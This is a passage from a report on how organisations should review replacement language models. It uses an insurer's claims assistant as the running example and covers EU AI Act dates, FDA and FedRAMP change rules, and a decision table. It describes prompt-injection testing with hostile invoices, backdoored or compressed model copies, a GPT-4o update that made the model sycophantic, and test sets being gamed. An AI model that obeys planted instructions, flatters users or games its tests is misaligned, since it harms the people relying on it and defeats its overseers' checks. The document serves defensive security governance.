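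A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr's example of a changed purpose is a company that uses a general-purpose AI system to build a tool that filters job applicants. The company is the provider of that tool even if it never alters the model. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if its personnel staff only use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates.

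The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but the assistant only summarises claim documents and issues small refunds. Using it to price health policies would therefore have a much greater legal effect than switching it from model A to model B.

### When the EU rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The same dates apply to the rule on deployers who become providers, as the European Commission's *Article 25* shows.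 A company that replaces the model in a recruitment tool today therefore has no duty under that rule.

The high-risk rules will apply to a high-risk system put into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

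Replacing the model in an old recruitment tool in 2028 could therefore bring the tool under rules that had not applied to it before. This gives companies a reason to replace models before the deadline and to avoid replacing them afterwards. Avoiding replacement could harm security if a company keeps a model that is easier to hijack than its successor.

The detailed standards are also late. Under the Act, a high-risk system is presumed to comply if it follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has listed for this purpose. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. ETSI's standard could help a provider organise its tests, but a system that follows it isn't yet presumed to comply.

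### Which swaps fall under a clear duty

The clearest duties today apply only to organisations that have accepted them. An organisation undergoing a HITRUST assessment that includes AI security must document, test and approve every model change. If an organisation's contracts or policies require it to follow ETSI's standard, it must evaluate every model it intends to use, including a compressed copy. In both cases, the organisation decides how much of the work is security testing.

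From December 2027, EU law will require providers to reassess a high-risk system after a model swap that they hadn't planned for and that affects compliance. A change of purpose will often be easier to recognise than a loss of robustness, at least until the Commission's guidelines appear.

These texts leave most other swaps to internal policy, such as replacing the language model in a bank's customer assistant, an ordinary office chatbot or a coding tool. They also largely don't cover changes that a supplier makes without telling the organisation, because most of these duties depend on the organisation knowing about the change.

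Other laws may still apply. If the claims department moved from model A to a hosted model, the insurer would have to consider data protection law because medical details would go to another company. That duty wouldn't require anyone to test how the new model responds to a hostile invoice.

The switch to model B doesn't move any data. None of these texts requires the insurer to repeat the security review unless it has committed to HITRUST's or ETSI's requirements. The insurer's own policy has to specify what counts as a different model, which tests to rerun, and who can stop the release if nobody has run them.

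## How to review a replacement in proportion to the change

The insurer's simplest policy would be to repeat the whole security review whenever a model changes. The insurer could instead treat a new model like any other software upgrade and let the claims department install it after the usual checks. There are good arguments for both policies.

### Full reviews and ordinary upgrades

People who favour a full review every time argue that small changes can have large effects. Compression can weaken a model's refusals, and an edited chat template can turn a harmless model hostile. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* cites a case from ordinary software, in which a single CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million systems. A full review also means that nobody has to judge in advance whether a change is small. The business unit would often make that judgement, and it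 has a reason to call the change small.

People who favour ordinary upgrades argue that delay is also a security risk, because the application keeps its known flaws while it waits. In one of ETSI's examples, an organisation fixes critical flaws in outside software components within 48 hours, which a three-month review would make impossible. Staff tired of waiting may also paste claim documents into an unreviewed public chatbot, although nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. KPMG's *How AI is changing model risk management* warns that treating every AI use as a formal model "over-governs, inflates cost, and creates bottlenecks". KPMG sells advice on this problem, but a security team with a hundred applications would probably agree.

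Much of the disagreement stems from how long reviews take. A scan takes seconds, and a computer can replay 200 hostile invoices overnight, so there is little reason to skip either. The slower work is done by people, such as writing new attacks or reading a supplier's contract. An organisation can therefore run the automated checks on every replacement and save its experts for the changes most likely to need them.

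*Proportional oversight* proposes something similar for the companies that develop models. Updates that add capabilities, features or platforms would need a full risk assessment, while minor performance improvements would need a simplified one or none. But it is hard to decide which updates are minor. The GPT-4o update that made the model excessively agreeable could easily have looked minor beforehand. It is safer to run the tests that take little effort first and use the results to help decide how much more review a change needs.

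### Conflicting advice in ETSI's guide

Each side could cite ETSI's guide, which recommends automatic security updates where possible but a new security assessment for a major update. It also suggests giving users a month's notice of a new model. The owner of the guide's imaginary chatbot patches the software automatically and runs regression tests, which check that existing features still work. The developer of an open model also updates the weights automatically, after testing each release for vulnerabilities. If the chatbot's supplier fails, the recovery plan is to switch to a backup supplier or a local model.

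The advice can conflict when people could classify a change in more than one way. For example, a supplier might release a new version of a model to block a newly discovered jailbreak. The organisation should install it quickly because it is a security fix, but it is also a new model, so users should have a month to prepare and testers may need to attack it first.

ETSI leaves the choice to the organisation. A reasonable compromise would be to install the fix as soon as it passes the automated tests, restrict what the application can do, and finish the review while it runs.

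### What research on software delivery found

The best-known evidence on change approval comes from DORA, a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software teams. According to sysdesign-wiki, a reference site on software design, DORA found that teams needing outside approval released changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to recover from failures. Outside approval "had no correlation with change fail rate", so these teams' changes were no less likely to fail. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with a formal external approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Google Cloud recommends replacing heavyweight approval with peer review, in which a colleague checks the change.

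These are correlations, and an organisation may add approvals because its changes often fail. More importantly, DORA counts a change as failed only when it disrupts the service and someone has to repair it. If model B obeyed 12% of planted instructions and nobody noticed, the switch would count as a success. The research therefore can't show whether security reviews of AI models prevent attacks.

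It does suggest that a committee that is far from the work, meets once a month and reads a form adds delay without making changes more reliable. Comparable measurements for model replacements don't seem to exist, so we don't know how long a typical re-review takes or how many harmful replacements it stops.

### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to let medical devices improve without losing control of them. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can authorise certain future changes when it authorises the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how this works for devices that use AI, and the FDA issued the current edition in August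 2025. The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether software or a person will carry it out. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data, retraining, performance tests and the update itself, and sets the pass marks in advance.
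- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests reduce the risks. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, adds that it should also consider all the changes together.

For example, a company whose software reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on new images every year. If the retrained software passes the agreed tests, the company records the results and releases it without applying again. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that a change needs a new application if it isn't in the plan or can't meet the pass marks. The FDA also generally has to review changes to the plan itself, so a manufacturer can't lower a pass mark on its own after failing a test.

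The insurer could write a similar plan for the claims assistant. The description would cover minor versions of model A from the same developer, running on the same servers. The protocol would specify the scan, the injection and refusal tests, and a comparison of summaries of old claims. The impact assessment would include the payment system's cap on refunds. The claims department could then install the next minor version within a day or two of its release. The plan wouldn't cover model B, because an unknown developer made it.

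A plan for "any future model from this supplier" would be too vague. The FDA expects each change to be specific and to keep the device within its intended use, and it considers some changes unsuitable for any plan. A manufacturer that retrains its own model knows what data it used, but the insurer may get only a page of release notes with a new version of model A, so it has to rely more on testing that version.

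Enforcement is different too. A device that departs from its authorised plan is generally illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek its seizure. An in-house security team has no comparable power unless the company gives it control over releases.

### FedRAMP's categories of change

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has moved from requiring permission for changes towards requiring notification. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers could stop asking the government for permission to improve their services. According to the announcement, the old requirement had been one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate versions for the government.

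FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the current rules, which become compulsory for existing certifications on 1 January 2027, with a grace period. A provider must assign each change to one of four categories.

| Category | FedRAMP's description or example | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Replacing a faulty component with a better version of the same thing | Makes the change without formal notice |
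| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service, without exposing federal customer data to new services | Notifies customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that uses federal customer data in a different way | Notifies customers 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
| Certification class change | Moving the service to a different class of certification | Gets a new assessment |

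These categories depend heavily on where data goes, which is only part of the risk of a model swap. Suppose a cloud service replaces GPT-5 with gpt-oss on the same servers. No data moves to a new service, so the change looks adaptive, and customers might hear about it only afterwards. Yet gpt-oss was far easier to hijack in CAISI's 2025 tests. FedRAMP's rules would arguably make this change transformative because it alters the service's risk profile, but the provider would have to test the model to know that the risk had changed.

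The record-keeping rules are easier to copy. For each notice, the provider must record why it chose the category, the reason for the change, an analysis of its impact, and the approver's name and title. It must also record how it categorised changes that needed no notice. An insurer that did the same could check later whether the claims department had been calling major changes routine.

Notification after the fact suits the insurer less well, because a certified cloud provider has its own security staff and a completed assessment, while a claims department usually has neither. FedRAMP can also require a provider to seek approval in advance as part of a corrective action plan. The insurer could adopt a similar rule and withdraw fast approval from any department that misuses it.

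### A decision table

The table below combines these ideas with the test results on model swaps. It is a starting point, and no organisation is known to have measured how well this exact scheme works. Hosted models have no files to scan.

| Replacement | File scan | Behaviour tests | Data and licence check | Approver | Staged release and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-supplier patch | Every new file | Saved injection, refusal and guardrail tests, plus a comparison of answers on real documents | Release notes and any changed terms | Application's owner, under a plan the security team has approved | Small share of requests first, with the old model ready |
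| New major version | Every new file | Saved tests and new attacks written for this model | New terms, data storage and retention | Security team | Low-risk work first, then a gradual increase |
| Different supplier | Every new file | As for a major version, after adjusting prompts and filters | Full check of supplier, contract and data location | Security team, with legal and data protection staff | As for a major version, with the old supplier's contract still active |
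| Community-altered copy | Every file, plus a comparison with the original developer's | As for a major version, plus a comparison with the original model and a backdoor scan if one is available | Who altered it, and the licences of both copy and original | Security team, after a written explanation of why the original won't do | Low-risk work only, without powerful tools at first |
| Emergency fallback | Before the emergency | Full tests before the emergency, repeated when prompts or tools change | Before the emergency | Security team in advance; a named manager makes the switch | Immediate, with fewer permissions and an end date |

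If a replacement fits two rows, the stricter one applies. A patch that fails a saved test moves to the row for a major version, whatever the supplier calls it. An organisation that compresses a model itself can also use the major-version row, because it knows who made the copy but not how compression affected the model's refusals.

### When permissions or data call for more

The same model needs more review in some applications than in others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists a new model deployment among the reasons for an unscheduled independent assessment. The guidelines give priority to applications that handle sensitive data, make decisions on their own or face the public. KPMG's criteria also include the effect on customers and dependence on a vendor.

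A workable rule is to move a replacement down one row in the table, stopping at the community-altered copy, if the application meets any of these conditions. A patch to an assistant that pays refunds would then need testing with new attacks and approval from the security team, while a patch to a tool that tidies meeting notes would not. If a replacement is already on the strictest row, the organisation can bring in outside testers and ask someone more senior to approve the change.

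The insurer's invented figures illustrate how much a model's permissions affect the value of a re-review. Model B would lose about $525 a month more than model A with a refund cap of $100, and about $5,250 more with a cap of $1,000. If a re-review costs $2,000 in staff time, preventing that loss would pay for the review in about four months at the lower cap and in less than two weeks at the higher one.

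Some requests combine a new model with new permissions. If the claims department wants to switch to model B and let the assistant edit policies, the security team should test both changes together, because model A's record with refunds doesn't show how model B would edit policies.

### Emergency fallbacks

Unlike with other replacements, an organisation may have to install a fallback within minutes, as after the sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5, so it has to do most of the review in advance.

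A fallback model's advance approval can go out of date. If the business unit changes the system prompt or adds a tool and tests only the main model, the fallback will have to work with a prompt or tool that nobody has tried on it. The saved tests should therefore run on both models whenever the approved configuration changes, and someone should occasionally practise switching to the fallback.

If no approved model is available, ETSI suggests a basic mode that uses prepared messages or fixed rules. In that mode, the insurer could show staff the claim documents without a summary and turn off automatic refunds. Claims would take longer, but the company wouldn't have to trust an untested model with its money.

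FedRAMP allows providers to make even transformative changes in an emergency without advance notice. They still have to notify customers, supply all the usual records afterwards and complete an assessment. An in-house policy should add a deadline, such as ten working days, by which the fallback model must be fully approved or withdrawn.

### The insurer's request for model B

Suppose the claims department tries to install model B and the deployment check blocks it. The claims manager submits a request, and the insurer works through the table. The assistant reads medical details and pays refunds, so the security team brings in an outside tester.

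| Step | Who decides | Result | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Claims manager | Asks for model B to save on hardware | Exact revision, reason and expected saving |
| Category | Security reviewer | Community-altered copy | Written reason for the category |
| File scan | Security reviewer | Pass | Scan results, tool versions, hashes and template comparison |
| Data and licence | Legal and data protection staff | Pass, because the data stays on the same servers and the licence allows the use | Licence and what is known about the person who compressed the model |
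| Behaviour tests | Outside tester | Fail, with 24 of 200 planted instructions obeyed | Every test, answer and setting |
| Decision | Head of security | Refused | Signed decision with reasons |

The security team has to choose the pass mark before the tests begin. If the insurer allows no failures in 200 trials, a model with a true failure rate of only 0.5% would be rejected 63% of the time. If it allows one failure, the same model would pass 74% of the time, but a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% would also pass about 20% of the time. The insurer allows one, and model B's 24 failures are well above either limit.

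The claims manager can appeal to the chief risk officer, who is responsible for the company's overall risk. The manager has a fair case, since the refund cap might keep the losses below the saving on hardware. But a stranger's copy could still contain a backdoor, and the insurer can compress model A itself and get most of the same saving. The chief risk officer upholds the refusal and asks for a version compressed in-house instead.

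The insurer reviews its own compressed copy using the row for a major version. The copy obeys one in 200 planted instructions and still refuses the requests that model A refused. The head of security approves it and signs its manifest. In the first week, the copy summarises the same claims as model A, but staff see only model A's answers. It then handles 5% of claims, with a person approving each refund, before it takes over the rest.

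A staged release like this reveals crashes, slow answers and bad summaries well, but is poor at revealing prompt injection. If the insurer receives 50 hostile invoices a month, 5% of claims over two weeks would include only one or two of them. Even model B, which follows the instructions in 12% of hostile invoices, would have only about a 14% chance of making a visible mistake. The security team should therefore add its own test invoices during the release and not treat two weeks without a visible mistake as proof that the model is safe.

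The insurer has to keep the old model ready to use, along with its prompts, templates and settings, which ETSI also recommends backing up. It should decide beforehand what would trigger a return to model A, such as one unauthorised refund. Switching back stops further harm, but it doesn't recover money already paid or documents already sent to an attacker.

### Where the process can still fail

Saved tests lose value over time because attackers develop new methods. Developers also learn which invoices are in the test set and adjust the system prompt until the model passes. The security team can reduce this by keeping some tests private and replacing a share of them every few months. It also needs new tests whenever the application gets a new tool.

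If a department can repeat a failed test, a model that should fail can eventually pass by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5% has about a 20% chance of passing one set of 200 trials, but about a 67% chance of passing at least one of five sets. The department should have to change something and explain the change before retesting, and the reviewer should see every earlier result.

Temporary exceptions tend to last. JPMorgan's supposedly temporary spreadsheets stayed in use, and a fallback model can become permanent in the same way, because finishing the review is nobody's most urgent task once the application works again. An end date in a document is easy to ignore, so it works better if the model is automatically removed from the approved list on that date, with a warning a week earlier, and if only someone senior to both the business unit and the reviewer can grant an extension.

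The most serious weakness is a reviewer who can advise against a change but cannot block it. A security analyst, like JPMorgan's reviewers, may face pressure from the department that wants the change, especially if that department brings in most of the company's revenue. The reviewer should report to someone outside that department, and the deployment system should accept only changes signed by the security team. A senior executive can still overrule a refusal, but should have to do so in writing, under their own name and for a limited time.
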